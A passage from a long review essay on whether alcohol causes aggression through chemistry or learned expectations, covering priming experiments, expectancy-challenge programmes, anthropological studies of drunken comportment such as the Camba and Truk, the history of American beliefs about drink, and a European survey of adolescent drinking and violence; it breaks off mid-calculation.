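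Subra, Muller and colleagues (2010), a French group, found a similar effect in *Effects of alcohol and weapon cues on aggressive thoughts and behaviors*. People recognised aggressive words faster after alcohol or weapon primes than after neutral ones. The alcohol prime was a photograph of a bottle, again shown for 300 milliseconds, according to Pacific Standard's *Alcohol Increases Aggression; No Drinking Required*. It seems fairly safe to conclude that people associate alcohol with aggression, which isn't very surprising. Pacific Standard's headline is a much stronger claim, since people can think about fighting without starting a fight.

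In their second experiment, Bartholow and Heinz asked 125 students to rate six magazine advertisements, either for alcohol or for products such as paper towels and cheese. The students then read about a man who, among other things, refuses to pay his rent until his flat is repainted, and they rated his hostility from 0 to 10. Those who had seen the alcohol advertisements gave him 7.94 on average and the others 6.95, a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations. Among students who did not expect alcohol to make them aggressive, there was no reliable difference between the two groups' ratings.

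That last result is important because it connects the effect to each person's beliefs. But the students had filled in a questionnaire about alcohol at the start of the same session, which could have helped some of them guess the purpose of the advertisements. None of them said so, but Bartholow and Heinz acknowledged that it would have been better to measure the beliefs on another day.

Friedman and colleagues did so in an experiment on behaviour. About eight weeks after measuring students' expectancies, they gave 75 of them a word-recognition task in which the name of a drink appeared for 40 milliseconds before each string of letters. Some students saw alcoholic drinks, such as beer or vodka, and others saw non-alcoholic ones. After 110 trials the computer appeared to crash. The experimenter politely admitted setting it up wrongly, said the student would have to redo the task, and handed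 over an "incident report" addressed to the head of the laboratory. Students could take revenge by giving the experimenter a bad rating.

The alcohol words did not make the students harsher overall, as the average rating was 6.09 out of 7 after alcohol words and 6.14 after the others. But after alcohol words, the students who most expected alcohol to make them aggressive gave lower ratings than those who least expected it to. After words like "juice", expectancy made no reliable difference.

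Friedman and colleagues found the same kind of pattern with nervousness. They told 71 male students to expect a meeting with a female student they didn't know, and asked whether they would prefer it to be long or short, alone or in a group, and face to face or online. After seeing alcohol words, men who believed that alcohol reduces tension were more willing to choose the more nerve-racking options. Men who believed that it makes people sociable or increases sexual desire did not show this effect, so only the belief about tension seemed to matter.

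This is close to what the script account predicts, because the same word affected people differently according to what they had learned to expect. But in both experiments the two groups had nearly the same average, so if alcohol words made the strongest believers more hostile, they must have made the weakest believers kinder to the experimenter than they would otherwise have been. Men who doubted that alcohol reduces tension must likewise have become more cautious about the meeting. If a person did not link alcohol with aggression, that would explain why the word "beer" had no effect on him, but not why it had the opposite effect. Chance could account for part of this in samples of this size.

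Pedersen, Vasquez and colleagues (2014), in *Are You Insulting Me?*, tested whether alcohol words could lead people to cause physical pain. They had 168 students write a short essay on abortion and exchange it with a fictitious student. After a word task like Friedman's, some received the comment "This is one of the worst essays I have ever read", others received "I don't even know where to begin", and a third group received no comment. Each student then decided how long the other person should keep a hand in painfully cold water, from 0 to 80 seconds.

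The alcohol words increased the time only after the ambiguous comment. Students who had been plainly insulted chose long times whatever words they had seen. In a second experiment, the effect of the words soon faded and depended on how hostile the other person seemed. This supports the view that automatic activation of the idea of alcohol changes how people see a situation, rather than giving them a lasting wish to retaliate.

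### How far to trust the priming results

Psychologists have disputed how well priming effects replicate, and the alcohol experiments give some reason for caution. At least two laboratories have found a link between alcohol pictures and aggressive words, but the effect on behaviour has been less consistent. Subra and colleagues found it in participants generally, Friedman and colleagues found it only in combination with people's expectancies, and Pedersen and colleagues found it only after an ambiguous insult. All three findings could be true, but researchers who can look for an effect in everyone, in people with certain expectancies, or after one kind of insult have several chances of finding one. Friedman and colleagues' result for aggression had a p value of about 0.03, which would be weak evidence if they had tried several such analyses.

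Later accounts have also made the evidence look more consistent than it is. Pedersen and colleagues cite Friedman's experiment as showing that people rated the experimenter more harshly after alcohol words, although the two average ratings were almost identical. Bruce Bartholow was an author of both papers and the 2006 one, so these experiments aren't fully independent.

Even if the effect is real, it can't explain much of the difference between drunk and sober people. Bartholow and Heinz suggest that bars could be risky even for customers who don't drink, because reminders of alcohol are all around them. But everyone in the bar sees the same reminders, so they can't explain why someone drinking whisky there would be more likely to start a fight than someone drinking lemonade.

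For the same reason, the balanced placebo design could miss automatic activation completely. In Lang's typical procedure, even the control group signed a form mentioning alcohol and saw vodka bottles. If those reminders made everyone slightly more aggressive, comparing the groups would not reveal the effect. The near-zero effect of belief in the pooled experiments is therefore better evidence against explanations based on excuses and misread feelings, which require people to think they have been drinking, than against activation.

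### Changing the belief

People who expect alcohol to make them aggressive report more aggression when they drink. Among Bartholow and Heinz's students, the correlation between this expectancy and having fought or seriously hurt someone while drinking was 0.21. But students may expect to be aggressive because they have already been in drunken fights. To find out whether the belief causes the behaviour, researchers would have to change the belief and see whether the behaviour changes too.

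Most attempts to change beliefs about alcohol have come from people who wanted to reduce drinking. If people drink because they expect alcohol to make them relaxed and sociable, weakening that expectation should make them drink less. Some programmes used an "expectancy challenge", which confronts people with evidence against their beliefs, much as Marlatt did with the man who relaxed after drinking near beer.

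*A review of expectancy theory and alcohol consumption* (Jones, Corbin and Fromme, 2001) describes three laboratory studies in which people drank more after words that brought the pleasant effects of alcohol to mind. In two others, people drank less after researchers strengthened their negative expectations. One field study had similar results. However, these experiments followed people's drinking for only an hour or two.

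The longer-term evidence was much weaker. Jones and colleagues reviewed seven prevention projects that tried to reduce positive expectancies. Only two checked whether the people whose beliefs changed were the ones who later drank differently, and neither found that they were. Two related studies found that expectancy challenges reduced drinking, but neither tested whether the change in belief was responsible. In two more, the challenge weakened people's positive expectancies, but they drank as much as before.

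A programme that changes beliefs about alcohol may reduce drinking for some other reason. Students who spend an evening discussing alcohol with a researcher may cut down because they have started counting their drinks, or because they know that someone will ask about their drinking. It therefore matters whether the people whose beliefs changed most also cut down most. Jones and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet securely linked a change in expectancy to a later change in drinking. There was slightly more support for strengthening negative expectations. In one study, patients whose treatment included this were doing better three months later than patients whose treatment did not.

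These trials are only indirect evidence about drunken behaviour, because they measured how much people drank and not how they treated each other afterwards. A man might stop believing that beer makes him charming and still drink it because his friends do. To test the script account directly, researchers would need to weaken people's belief that alcohol makes them aggressive, give them a drink some weeks later and then provoke them. Judging by Briddell and Wilson's attempt, telling people what alcohol does would not be enough to weaken that belief.

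## How drunken behaviour differs between societies and periods

Anthropologists can compare people who have learned different things about drinking since childhood, and can watch them drink far more than a laboratory would allow. But they control almost nothing about the drinking they observe. They don't decide how much people drink, and they rarely measure anyone's blood alcohol.

In *Drunken Comportment* (1969), MacAndrew and Edgerton used this kind of evidence to attack the disinhibition account, which they called the conventional wisdom. Time magazine's review, *The Rules of Drunkenness*, opened with a Japanese proverb that the man drinks the wine at the first drink and the wine drinks the man by the third. The reviewer thought all drinking cultures had much the same idea.

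### The argument in steps

MacAndrew and Edgerton's case runs roughly like this:

1. If alcohol dissolved restraint through its chemical action, it should do so in everyone who drinks enough of it.
2. In some societies, people get extremely drunk and still don't fight or make sexual advances.
3. In others, people misbehave when drunk on some occasions and not on others, or in one period and not in the next.
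4. Even where drunken behaviour is wild, drinkers keep within certain limits.
5. A chemical can't tell a religious festival from a tavern, or a permitted act from a forbidden one. People can, so they must have learned how to behave when drunk.

Their argument was only about drunken comportment, and mainly about what they called changes for the worse, such as violence and sexual misconduct.

The final step is the least secure. Steps two to four count against the view that alcohol simply removes restraint, but alcohol could also produce different behaviour at a festival and in a tavern by narrowing attention, because drinkers have different things to attend to in each.

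### Very drunk and peaceful

The Camba of eastern Bolivia are the best-known example of the second step. Dwight Heath, then a graduate student at Yale, studied them in 1956 and spent his weekends drinking with them. According to Hague's *The tippling point*, they drank 180-proof rum (90 percent alcohol) at parties that lasted all weekend. Heath saw no arguments and no verbal or sexual aggression. People chatted pleasantly or sat in silence, and those who drank too much passed out until they were ready for more. *Drinking Culture* (2008) adds that they sat in a circle and toasted one another more and more lavishly, though in that account the parties took place only twice a month.

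This case helps with the problem of dose, because the Camba remained peaceful even though they drank until they passed out, well beyond the levels reached in the laboratory experiments.

The disinhibition account could still explain the Camba if they had no hostility for alcohol to release. But one tentative interpretation of their drinking is that it allowed them to manage contact with people they otherwise feared or mistrusted. If so, they had at least some bad feeling to release. The impairment account fits the Camba better, because a drinker whose narrowed attention is on a neighbour raising a glass to him has no reason to hit anyone.

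In Takashima, a Japanese island village described in the same article, aggression was unheard of, but drinkers did let themselves go by local standards. Villagers considered a party out of hand when people started to sing or, worse, to dance. Mac Marshall, an anthropologist who updated the book's evidence for the 1983 volume on disinhibition, made a similar point about societies where people show that they are drunk by joking with a relative they are supposed to avoid. An observer who looks only for fights and sexual advances will miss such behaviour. Some loosening of restraint may therefore be more common than the peaceful cases suggest, with each society determining what form it takes.

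### The same people on different occasions

Drunken behaviour might differ between peoples because their bodies respond differently to alcohol. Marshall thought the research on this was inconclusive. He also thought the question mattered little, because the same person can behave in very different ways after drinking, and he collected several examples of this.

| Place | Observer | Orderly drinking | Disorderly drinking |
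|---|---|---|---|
| Chichicastenango, Guatemala | Ruth Bunzel | At ceremonies, men keep their dignity and carry out their duties | In secular drinking places, they dance, weep, quarrel and behave erotically |
| Chippewa communities, Minnesota | Joseph Westermeyer | In white bars, people behave much as they do when sober | In Indian bars, they soon become loud and unsteady, and may later cry, argue and fight |
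| Central Mexico and Oaxaca under Spanish rule | William Taylor | At fiestas and harvest rites, villagers drink heavily with little violence | In taverns, violence is much more common |

The usual drink in the Mexican villages was pulque, the fermented sap of the agave plant. The Aztecs had called it "four hundred rabbits" because it affected drinkers in so many ways.

The most obvious objection is that people may have drunk more on the disorderly occasions, and none of these observers measured how much anyone drank. The ceremonial drinkers in Guatemala were certainly not sober, though. Bunzel reported that some needed help to get from one place to the next, and they still did what the ceremony required. But the impairment account would also predict this, because a ceremony gives a drunk man something definite to attend to.

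The Chippewa example is harder to explain by the dose or the drinker's attention. Westermeyer could watch the same person drink in the restrained style at a white bar and in the "Indian" style at an Indian bar on the same evening. Acquaintances who unexpectedly ran into him in an Indian bar switched to the restrained style while they talked to him, then switched back. They could evidently control their behaviour when they had a reason to. But the loud talk and staggering began after only one or two drinks, so these observations are weaker evidence about people who have had ten drinks.

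At Sioux drinking parties on the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, people became lively before they had drunk anything. When someone opened a bottle, the mood in the room changed before everybody had had a drink. Alcohol can't explain that. A learned idea of drunkenness might, but people may also have arrived in a good mood.

Drunken behaviour can also change over a fairly short period. Edwin Lemert, a sociologist who had worked in the Pacific, told the conference that men and women on Rarotonga, in the Cook Islands, once drank home brew together at very large parties. Older islanders told him that this had led to too much adultery and too many illegitimate children. In one village a man led the effort to change the custom, and the women stopped drinking with the men. The men went on drinking home brew in small groups in the bush, where they controlled themselves fairly well and threw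 out anyone who didn't.

Lemert thought the change in the islanders' drunken behaviour was a problem for MacAndrew and Edgerton, whose theory describes such customs but doesn't explain why people change them. It is at least as much of a problem for the conventional wisdom, because the islanders changed without giving up drink. The men's self-control is better evidence against the conventional wisdom than the exclusion of the women, which would have reduced the adultery whatever alcohol does to people.

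### Truk's weekend warriors

Marshall did fieldwork on Truk, a group of islands in Micronesia now called Chuuk, and described it in his 1979 book *Weekend Warriors*. In the village of Peniyesene, young men drank whatever they could get, from gin to home brew, and then brawled in public to build a reputation for bravery. They swaggered, practised kung fu moves and shouted the Trukese war cry.

By their mid-thirties, the men had stopped behaving this way. Marshall reported that they drank the same things in about the same amounts as before, but the village now expected them to be responsible and ridiculed any man who still carried on like a youth. He argued that these expectations explained the change, rather than any strengthening of the men's consciences with age.

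Some of the change in this comparison may come from age itself, because young men in many places fight more than older men whether or not they have been drinking. Marshall's account of how the fights began is stronger evidence. The drinkers sat in a circle and passed round a cup. Several times he saw a man stay out of the circle, join it for perhaps one drink, and then attack somebody or go down to the village to make trouble.

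The Trukese count a person as drunk after a single drink. They call drunks crazy, the word they also use for people with a mental illness, and compare them to animals that cannot understand what anyone says to them. A man who wants a fight therefore needs people to see him drink, but he has good reason not to drink much, because a man who is really drunk will probably lose. This is about as close as an anthropologist can get to a natural placebo experiment. Unlike Lang's participants, these men know how little they have drunk, so they need other people to believe they are drunk but don't have to believe it themselves.

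### Time out

MacAndrew and Edgerton explain such behaviour by saying that some societies treat drunkenness as a time out, when people hold one another less responsible than usual for what they do. Heath gives Mardi Gras and New Year's Eve as familiar examples in *Drinking Culture*. People who get drunk on those days can do things that others would not excuse on an ordinary day.

On the disinhibition account, this freedom comes from a change in the drinker's brain, whereas MacAndrew and Edgerton argue that it comes from other people, who can refuse to grant it. Commenting on Marshall's chapter at the conference, MacAndrew called it an option that the drinker need not use and that others need not accept. He had overheard an example in a university cafeteria. A woman asked a man what had got into him the night before, and he said he guessed he had got pretty smashed. She asked whether that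 was the best he could do, and the conversation got worse from there. Other people can also reject the excuse by saying that the drinker wasn't that drunk.

Drinkers who want to be excused therefore have to make it obvious that they are drunk. Marshall said they might stagger, slur their words or carry a beer can around. On this view, people sometimes exaggerate their staggering and slurring as a signal, although both are usually treated as direct physical effects of alcohol.

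### What stays forbidden

Some acts remain forbidden even during a time out. MacAndrew and Edgerton called this the within-limits clause. Suppose the young men of a village fight their rivals whenever they are drunk, but never hit an old woman or sleep with a sister. This pattern makes more sense if the men have learned which acts drunkenness excuses, because if alcohol had disabled their consciences, it should have removed all of these restraints.

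The limits on drunken behaviour can change with age and setting. A Trukese man of 40 has to observe a limit that did not apply to him at 25, and a man in Chichicastenango has narrower limits at a ceremony than in a tavern. These changes are harder to explain than fixed limits if alcohol weakens every restraint by the same amount, so that only the strongest survive. That explanation could account for why drunk people brawl but still avoid incest, since the taboo on incest is presumably stronger.

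The limits also differ between societies. One Shona community in southern Africa, which Joan May studied in the early 1970s, did not accept alcohol as an excuse for violence at all. According to Room's *Intoxication and bad behaviour* (2001), drunkenness in English-speaking countries is some excuse but not a very good one, and other cultures seem to have reached similar compromises.

Lemert doubted that tolerance always means forgiveness. The Salish Indians he knew on the Northwest coast often did little about a drunken assault at the time, but they remembered it. They told him about an eye lost in a brawl, a baby burned on a stove after its drunken father knocked it over, and a woman whose companions were believed to have pushed her off a boat. The victims or their relatives often waited until they were drunk themselves to take revenge. Lemert suspected that many Indian communities let drunken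 violence pass because they had no way to punish it.

MacAndrew replied that the book's chapter on limits covered cases like this. It does to some extent, but the reply also shows how flexible the theory is. If drunk people misbehave, they are taking time out, and if they behave well, or are punished later for misbehaving, they have reached a limit. To test the theory, an observer would have to find out what the limits are before watching people drink.

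### Why drunkenness should excuse anything

The philosopher Herbert Fingarette asked at the conference why drunkenness should excuse what a man does. If the man knows that drink will make him irresponsible, Fingarette argued, he is surely to blame for drinking. Marshall answered that Fingarette was assuming human behaviour is sensible. Nearly 20 years later, Room still listed the question among those that researchers needed to answer.

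Some societies regard a drunk person as temporarily someone else. Room notes that people in some places compare intoxication to possession by spirits. He sees a more rationalistic version of the same idea in Canadian court decisions that treated extreme drunkenness as potentially "akin to automatism", where automatism is the legal term for acting without conscious control.

Margaret MacKenzie, an anthropologist who had worked in Rarotonga, gave a more everyday example. A drunk headmaster flirted with her at a dance one evening. She was due to visit his school the next morning and asked whether she would see him there. He told her not to talk about that, because "I'm not that person here." She explained that in some societies a person is a collection of roles, with a different name for each. She had seen drunk people in Rarotonga switch roles as soon as something happened that required a different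 one.

People also pretend to be drunk, which suggests they gain something by it. In Tahiti, Robert Levy watched drinkers who had seemed dramatically uncoordinated regain their coordination as soon as something interested them. Salish drinkers sobered up when they had to start a motor or steer a boat through dangerous water, and then became drunk again. Room's review describes such pretence as fairly widespread, and more common among people on the weaker side of a cultural boundary and among the young where older people hold the power, the groups that would have most trouble getting away with the same behaviour sober.

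Courts have sometimes strengthened the excuse. Taylor found that judges in colonial Mexico often treated drunkenness as a reason for a lighter sentence. One judge complained that Indians drank before committing crimes because they counted on "the security of not being punished". Jerrold Levy and Stephen Kunitz similarly suggested that Navajo men got drunk so that they could beat their wives, rather than beating them because they were drunk.

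The pretence shows that drunkenness is a useful excuse, but not that most drunk people are pretending. When Lang asked how deliberate the behaviour was, Marshall said it was definitely deliberate on Truk. Lang thought it was more often a habit in the United States. Someone who has repeatedly got away with being aggressive after a few drinks may, without planning to, become aggressive the next time they drink.

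### Learning how to be drunk

MacAndrew and Edgerton argued that people learn drunken behaviour much as they learn any other custom, by seeing what others do and what others let them get away with. Later fieldworkers observed some of this learning. Marshall reported that crowds of children, from about four years old to twelve or thirteen, gathered to watch the drunk young men of Peniyesene, whose antics were the most exciting event of the day. By eight or ten, the boys were copying the men's swagger. They searched the undergrowth for empty bottles, sniffed them, staggered about giving the war cry, and giggled when they fell over, which the men did not.

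A young Teton Sioux man told the researcher Gerald Mohatt about his first time drinking, when he was 14. On the way home he threw away his hat because he had seen drunks do that. He was deliberately imitating them, which is different from forgetting a hat, as alcohol might well make someone do.

These stories show that children learn the outward style of drunkenness before or during their first experience of it, but not that the style would disappear if nobody taught it. The boys on Truk were copying men who had been drinking, and the alcohol may have affected how those men behaved.

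MacAndrew and Edgerton wanted to explain how whole peoples had learned to behave when drunk. Most of the native peoples of North America had no alcohol until Europeans brought it, and colonists soon decided that Indians could not hold their drink. Many early reports describe drunken Indians attacking one another, but MacAndrew and Edgerton also found many in which the drinkers sat around, talked, prayed or fell asleep. They concluded that Indians had learned drunken violence by watching white traders and frontiersmen.

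In their view, Indians also had their own reasons to accept drunkenness as an excuse. They already believed that dreams, witchcraft or a spirit could make people do things they were not fully responsible for, and liquor fitted easily into that list. In the 1630s, after one Indian had killed another, a French missionary was told that the brandy had committed the murder. Benjamin Franklin described a similar excuse from around 1750. He had given rum to the Indians he was negotiating with at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and they spent the night fighting and chasing one another with burning sticks. The next day three elders apologised and blamed the rum.

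Marshall suggested that Europeans had exported their beliefs about drink along with their behaviour. In the late sixteenth century, the English writer Thomas Nash listed eight kinds of drunkard, including the ape, the lion and the swine. In the twentieth century, anthropologists found villagers in Peru and in Oaxaca who said that drink gives a person the blood of a monkey, then of a lion, then of a pig. Three peoples are unlikely to have thought of the same animals independently. Marshall also proposed that the belief in disinhibition may be only a European folk belief that colonists spread around the world, though he admitted to the conference that this was a rather grandiose conclusion.

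Joy Leland, another anthropologist, was not satisfied with the idea that people learned all this from the frontier. It doesn't explain where the Europeans got their ideas about drink, or why Indians kept up the behaviour long after the frontiersmen had gone.

### When Americans began to blame drink for violence

In his chapter, Harry Levine answers part of Leland's question, at least for the English colonists and their descendants. He found that white Americans had not always believed the conventional wisdom about themselves.

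Colonial Americans drank enough alcohol to have noticed its effects. At a minister's funeral in 1685, the mourners drank a barrel of wine and two barrels of cider. George Washington's contract with his gardener included four dollars at Christmas, "with which he may be drunk for four days and nights". Even Puritans called liquor the good creature of God.

American colonists knew that alcohol made people clumsy. Plymouth's law defined a drunk as someone who lisped, staggered, vomited or could not do his job because of drink. Newspapers reported that drunk people had fallen into ships' holds or frozen to death. Colonists worried mostly about the harm drinkers did to themselves and the work they failed to do. They were terrified of fire and always looking for its causes. Massachusetts banned smoking outdoors to prevent fires, yet in Charlestown the night watchmen who looked out for them had permits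 to sell liquor.

Colonists also knew that brawlers, robbers and murderers were often drunk, but they blamed the crimes on bad company in taverns, the lack of police, or human wickedness. Most of the sailors and townsmen who fought at Philadelphia's election in 1742 had probably been drinking, but afterwards everyone blamed other people rather than the liquor. Puritan ministers came closest to blaming alcohol, since they thought that drunkenness opened a person to the devil. But they could not say that alcohol caused a sin without excusing the sinner.

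The colonists made an exception for Indians, whom they regarded as naturally savage and whose own explanation they were willing to accept. Levine disagreed with MacAndrew and Edgerton's proposal that Indians learned from whites to use drink as an excuse, because he found no sign that English colonists excused themselves in this way. He also cited a 1785 dictionary of English slang, which contains dozens of expressions for drinking and being drunk but none for a "mean drunk" or for faking drunkenness.

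The change began at the end of the eighteenth century. In a pamphlet first published in 1784, the physician Benjamin Rush claimed that spirits produced fraud, theft and murder. By 1836 the temperance movement, which campaigned against drink, had gained mass support and was committed to total abstinence. One of its writers wrote that John Wilkes Booth lost his nerve when he saw Abraham Lincoln in the theatre, and could shoot him only after running out for brandy.

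The movement also had statistics. Samuel Chipman visited the jails and poorhouses of every county in New York State and reported in 1834 that more than five-sixths of the people held on criminal charges were "intemperate". The figure depended on the jailers' judgement and means little unless we know how many people outside the jails drank as much, but it does show how differently Americans now thought about drunken criminals.

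Levine's explanation is that Americans had changed their minds about what keeps people in order. Colonists expected the family, the church and the magistrate to control people's behaviour, by whipping them if necessary. The nineteenth-century middle class believed that a free society depended on each person's self-control, so they began to see anything that relaxed people as dangerous. The use of the word "inhibit" also changed. Until about 1800, people spoke of a law or another person inhibiting someone, but not of inhibiting themselves. This fits Room's view that a society can change its drunken behaviour, but only through substantial social change.

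Levine called the work tentative. Most of his evidence comes from ministers, lawmakers and newspapers, and a sociologist at the conference complained that the history of drinking in America was too often the history of Massachusetts. Some earlier statements also sound much like the later view. In 1686 a murderer named Morgan warned the crowd at his execution that a man in drink "is ready to commit all manner of Sin". Levine read this as a warning about wicked people rather than about alcohol, which is plausible, though the distinction is subtle. Taylor's evidence suggests that Spaniards in colonial Mexico already thought alcohol could cause crime by itself. The idea is therefore older than the nineteenth century, when it became common among white Americans as a belief about themselves.

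The colonial evidence fits poorly with the simplest version of the script account. If people become violent when drunk because they believe that alcohol makes them violent, the colonists, who did not believe this, should have been peaceful when drunk, and many were not. Levine answered that they needed no theory about alcohol, because everyone understood getting drunk as a way of announcing that one was taking time out from strict morality. That would explain their behaviour, but so would the impairment account, and it is hard to tell from court records and sermons which is right.

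Behaviour seems to have changed along with the belief. Once respectable men stopped routinely drinking all day, some began to binge alone to escape the strain of self-control. Levine thought that such a man, if he meant to visit a prostitute or start a fight, would very likely get drunk first. But people could worry more about drunken violence without it increasing. Susanna Barrows, a historian of Europe, told the conference that people in nineteenth-century Britain and France increasingly linked violence with liquor even as murder and serious assault were becoming rarer.

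## Tests and criticisms of the cultural explanation

In 1984 Robin Room argued that anthropologists tended to understate the harm that drinking did in the places they studied. Goodwin explains in *The Elephant in the Room* that Room contrasted this "problem deflation" with the "problem inflation" of people who exaggerate the harm.

Part of Room's explanation was that many ethnographers belonged to a "wet generation" that came of age as American attitudes to alcohol became more liberal. They may not have wanted to sound like temperance campaigners. Anthropologists of the time also liked to explain a custom by showing how it kept a society in order, which draws attention away from harmful customs.

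David Levinson reviewed research on American drinkers for Room and Collins, and ended his review with a newspaper story about a hotel manager who hosted academic conferences. The manager liked the anthropologists, who drank heavily in the bar and went to sleep. The psychologists also drank heavily, but became loud and argumentative.

### What a fieldworker can miss

Even an unbiased observer can miss violence if it is fairly rare. If fights broke out at 6 percent of drinking parties, a fieldworker who went to 50 of them would still have nearly a one in 20 chance of seeing no fights. In a village with a party every weekend, that rate would mean about three fights a year. A guest is also unlikely to see what happens when a drunk man gets home.

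The lack of blood alcohol measurements matters even for the Camba, whose drunkenness nobody doubts. Kilian, Klinger and colleagues (2024), in *National and regional prevalence of interpersonal violence from others' alcohol use*, report that the risk of aggression seems to rise with blood alcohol and then drop at very high levels. People who drink nearly pure alcohol might pass quickly through the dangerous range and fall asleep. That can't fully explain why the Camba were peaceful, because they woke up and started drinking again, so they must have passed through that range several times in a weekend.

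Ethnographers had a good reason to concentrate on ordinary drinking. Earlier researchers had mostly studied alcoholism, which can't show how most drinkers behave. Goodwin quotes Dwight Heath, who described the anthropologist's subject as alcohol "in the normal course of workaday affairs". Fieldworkers also recorded plenty of harm where they found it, including the brawls Marshall reported on Truk and the injuries the Salish described to Lemert. Experimenters can control the dose, but Fagan (1990) notes in *Intoxication and Aggression* that most of their participants were mildly drunk students under simulated stress. These replies are fair, but observations of homes and hospitals in the societies that looked peaceful are still missing.

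MacAndrew and Edgerton chose their cases to refute the claim that alcohol makes people misbehave everywhere, and a few good counterexamples are enough for that. To find out how common peaceful drunkenness is, researchers need a sample that wasn't chosen to make a point. Levinson cites a study by Schaefer (1973), who read ethnographic reports on a probability sample of 60 small-scale and folk societies. Men got drunk at least occasionally in 46 of them and got into drunken brawls in 24.

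So drunkenness without brawling is not rare, which supports MacAndrew and Edgerton. But Schaefer had to rely on the kind of reports Room criticised. If some ethnographers left out brawls or never saw one, the count of 24 is too low. The count also excludes other violence, such as wife-beating, and doesn't measure how often the men fought when sober.

### Who accepts the excuse

In 1978 the anthropologist Thomas Hill published a study of Native Americans in Sioux City, Iowa, that challenged the idea that drunkenness is a "time out" from the usual rules. Hill found that people who were offended by drunken conduct punished it, whereas the time-out idea predicts that they would let it pass.

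A companion study, *Life Styles And Drinking Patterns Of Urban Indians* (Hill, 1980), suggests why the idea was too simple for this community. Its members used several sets of standards for drinking, some of which treated heavy, frequent drinking as acceptable. A man could therefore behave properly by the standards of his drinking companions and still outrage his relatives. MacAndrew and Edgerton could say that he had gone beyond the limits, but they would have to specify whose limits they meant.

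The psychologist Philip Tetlock had made a related suggestion at the 1981 conference. He compared a drinker who offers an excuse to a defendant, and the people affected by the drinker's behaviour to the prosecution. Whether they accept the excuse should depend on how bad the consequences were, whether the drinker could have foreseen them, and what he has done before. Victims should be the least willing to accept it. Tetlock called this largely an open question, but his suggestion fits what Hill found.

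Room reassessed *Drunken Comportment* in 2001. He accepted that drunken behaviour varies between cultures and asked why. He discussed four factors: whether drinking is routine or special, how far people define intoxication as time out, whether they hold the drinker responsible, and how often people pretend to be drunk.

Room compares spirit possession with the Canadian legal idea of intoxication "akin to automatism". Robichaud Law's *Self-induced intoxication defences in sexual assault cases* describes the case behind that idea, in which a court acquitted a man named Daviault of sexual assault because of how drunk he had been. Parliament responded by restricting the defence. Mondaq's *What is automatism and can it justify violent criminal behaviour in Canada* explains that the Supreme Court later struck down that law because it risked punishing people who were innocent of the offence charged.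 The government then introduced another bill.

The Court also noted that alcohol alone is unlikely to produce such a state, so this is a smaller concession to drunkenness than it looks. *An International Comparison and Review of Self-Induced Intoxication Causing Automatism* finds that courts elsewhere are also very reluctant to allow defences based on a state that people brought on themselves. An ordinary drunk in these countries can't count on much leniency from a judge, so any time out he gets must come mainly from the people around him.

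Responsibility is hard to assign because the drinker makes at least two choices, whether to drink and what to do afterwards. Alan Marlatt told the 1981 conference about a murder trial at which he had testified. The defendant had started drinking early in the morning, for no particular reason. Later that day a man in a bar insulted him, and he shot him dead. The defendant could hardly have foreseen the insult when he took his first drink. The lawyers also argued about whether he was an alcoholic, since an alcoholic might not be responsible even for that first drink. Puzzles like this may help explain the compromises over responsibility that Room described.

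Pretended drunkenness could help researchers measure how well drunkenness works as an excuse. Room thought pretence marked situations where alcohol is especially useful as an excuse. If he is right, it should be rare in places like the Shona community that refused to excuse drunken violence. A fieldworker could check this without asking anyone what they believe about alcohol.

### Routine drinking and special drinking

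The remaining factor is the contrast between "wet" societies, where alcohol is an ordinary part of daily life, and "dry" ones, where people set it apart. The usual picture is of an Italian family having wine with dinner and a group of Finns getting drunk on Saturday night. Levinson's review describes a similar difference within the United States. Many Southerners did not drink, but those who did were more likely to binge occasionally and become belligerent.

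Crime figures seemed consistent with this. In one study of the Memphis area, the killer or the victim had been drinking in 80 percent of homicide cases. So had 60 percent of a sample of violent offenders in Mississippi and 58 percent of violent prisoners in North Carolina. Figures from other states were generally below 50 percent. However, the Memphis study's inclusion of victims makes a high figure more likely than in a study of offenders alone.

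Levinson considered two explanations for the Southern pattern. One was that the South has a culture of violence, but later researchers found that the link between Southern birth and homicide was no longer significant once they controlled for poverty. The other, proposed by researchers in Finland, was that people in a strict, patriarchal culture suppress their aggression and release it when they drink. This is the disinhibition account, with culture causing the aggression to build up. It predicts that people who release aggression in one way should have less to release in others, but the research Levinson cites found that different forms of aggression tend to go together.

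The contrast between wet and dry societies is weaker than it sounds. In *The Cultural Context of Adolescent Drinking and Violence in 30 European Countries*, Felson, Savolainen and colleagues (2011) used a 2003 survey of 84,070 pupils aged 15 and 16. Their results can be used to check several parts of the contrast separately.

| Region | Drunk in the past month | Drank more than five times, never drunk | Effect of drinking on violence | Effect of getting drunk on violence | Strongly link heavy drinking with violent crime |
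|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic | 41.6% | 1.0% | 2.24 | 1.57 | 72.0% |
| Eastern Europe | 31.3% | 4.1% | 1.60 | 1.46 | 62.0% |
| Central Europe | 35.8% | 9.4% | 0.58 | 0.85 | 64.1% |
| Mediterranean | 20.7% | 12.2% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 72.6% |
| Turkey | 7.6% | 2.4% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 86.9% |

Nordic and Mediterranean pupils differed in the expected direction, which Felson and colleagues took as support for the contrast. But even in the Mediterranean countries, only about one pupil in eight drank often without getting drunk. Turkish pupils did little of either kind of drinking. Within the Nordic group, Danes were twice as likely as Icelanders to have been drunk. Pupils in the two regions had five or more drinks in a row about as often, though Felson and colleagues suspected that Mediterranean pupils drank them more slowly and with food.

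Britain is also hard to place on the scale from wet to dry drinking cultures. Treiber and Svensson (2026), in *Self-Control, Intoxication and Violence*, cite surveys in which one in three British teenagers drank weekly, compared with one in ten Swedes, but people in both countries drank heavily when they drank. The British therefore drink as often as people in a wet culture but as much at a time as people in a dry one. A single scale combines frequency, quantity, company and attitudes, which don't reliably vary together.

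### Does belief explain the differences?

Teenagers who drink a lot may also be prone to fighting, drunk or sober. Levinson noted that young people who are aggressive when drinking tend to be aggressive at other times as well. Felson and colleagues dealt with this by comparing drinking's relationship to ever having been in a fight with its relationship to having fought only for reasons unrelated to alcohol. They assumed that alcohol could not have caused the sober fights, so any extra risk in the first relationship should come from alcohol itself.

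In Finland, pupils who had drunk six or more times in the past month had 4.18 times the odds of having fought as pupils who hadn't drunk at all. (The odds are the chance that something happened divided by the chance that it didn't.) For sober fighting the figure was 2.14. Felson and colleagues added up the gaps for light, medium and frequent drinkers:

$$(1.65 - 1.29) + (3.06 - 1.88) + (4.18 - 2.14) = 3.58$$

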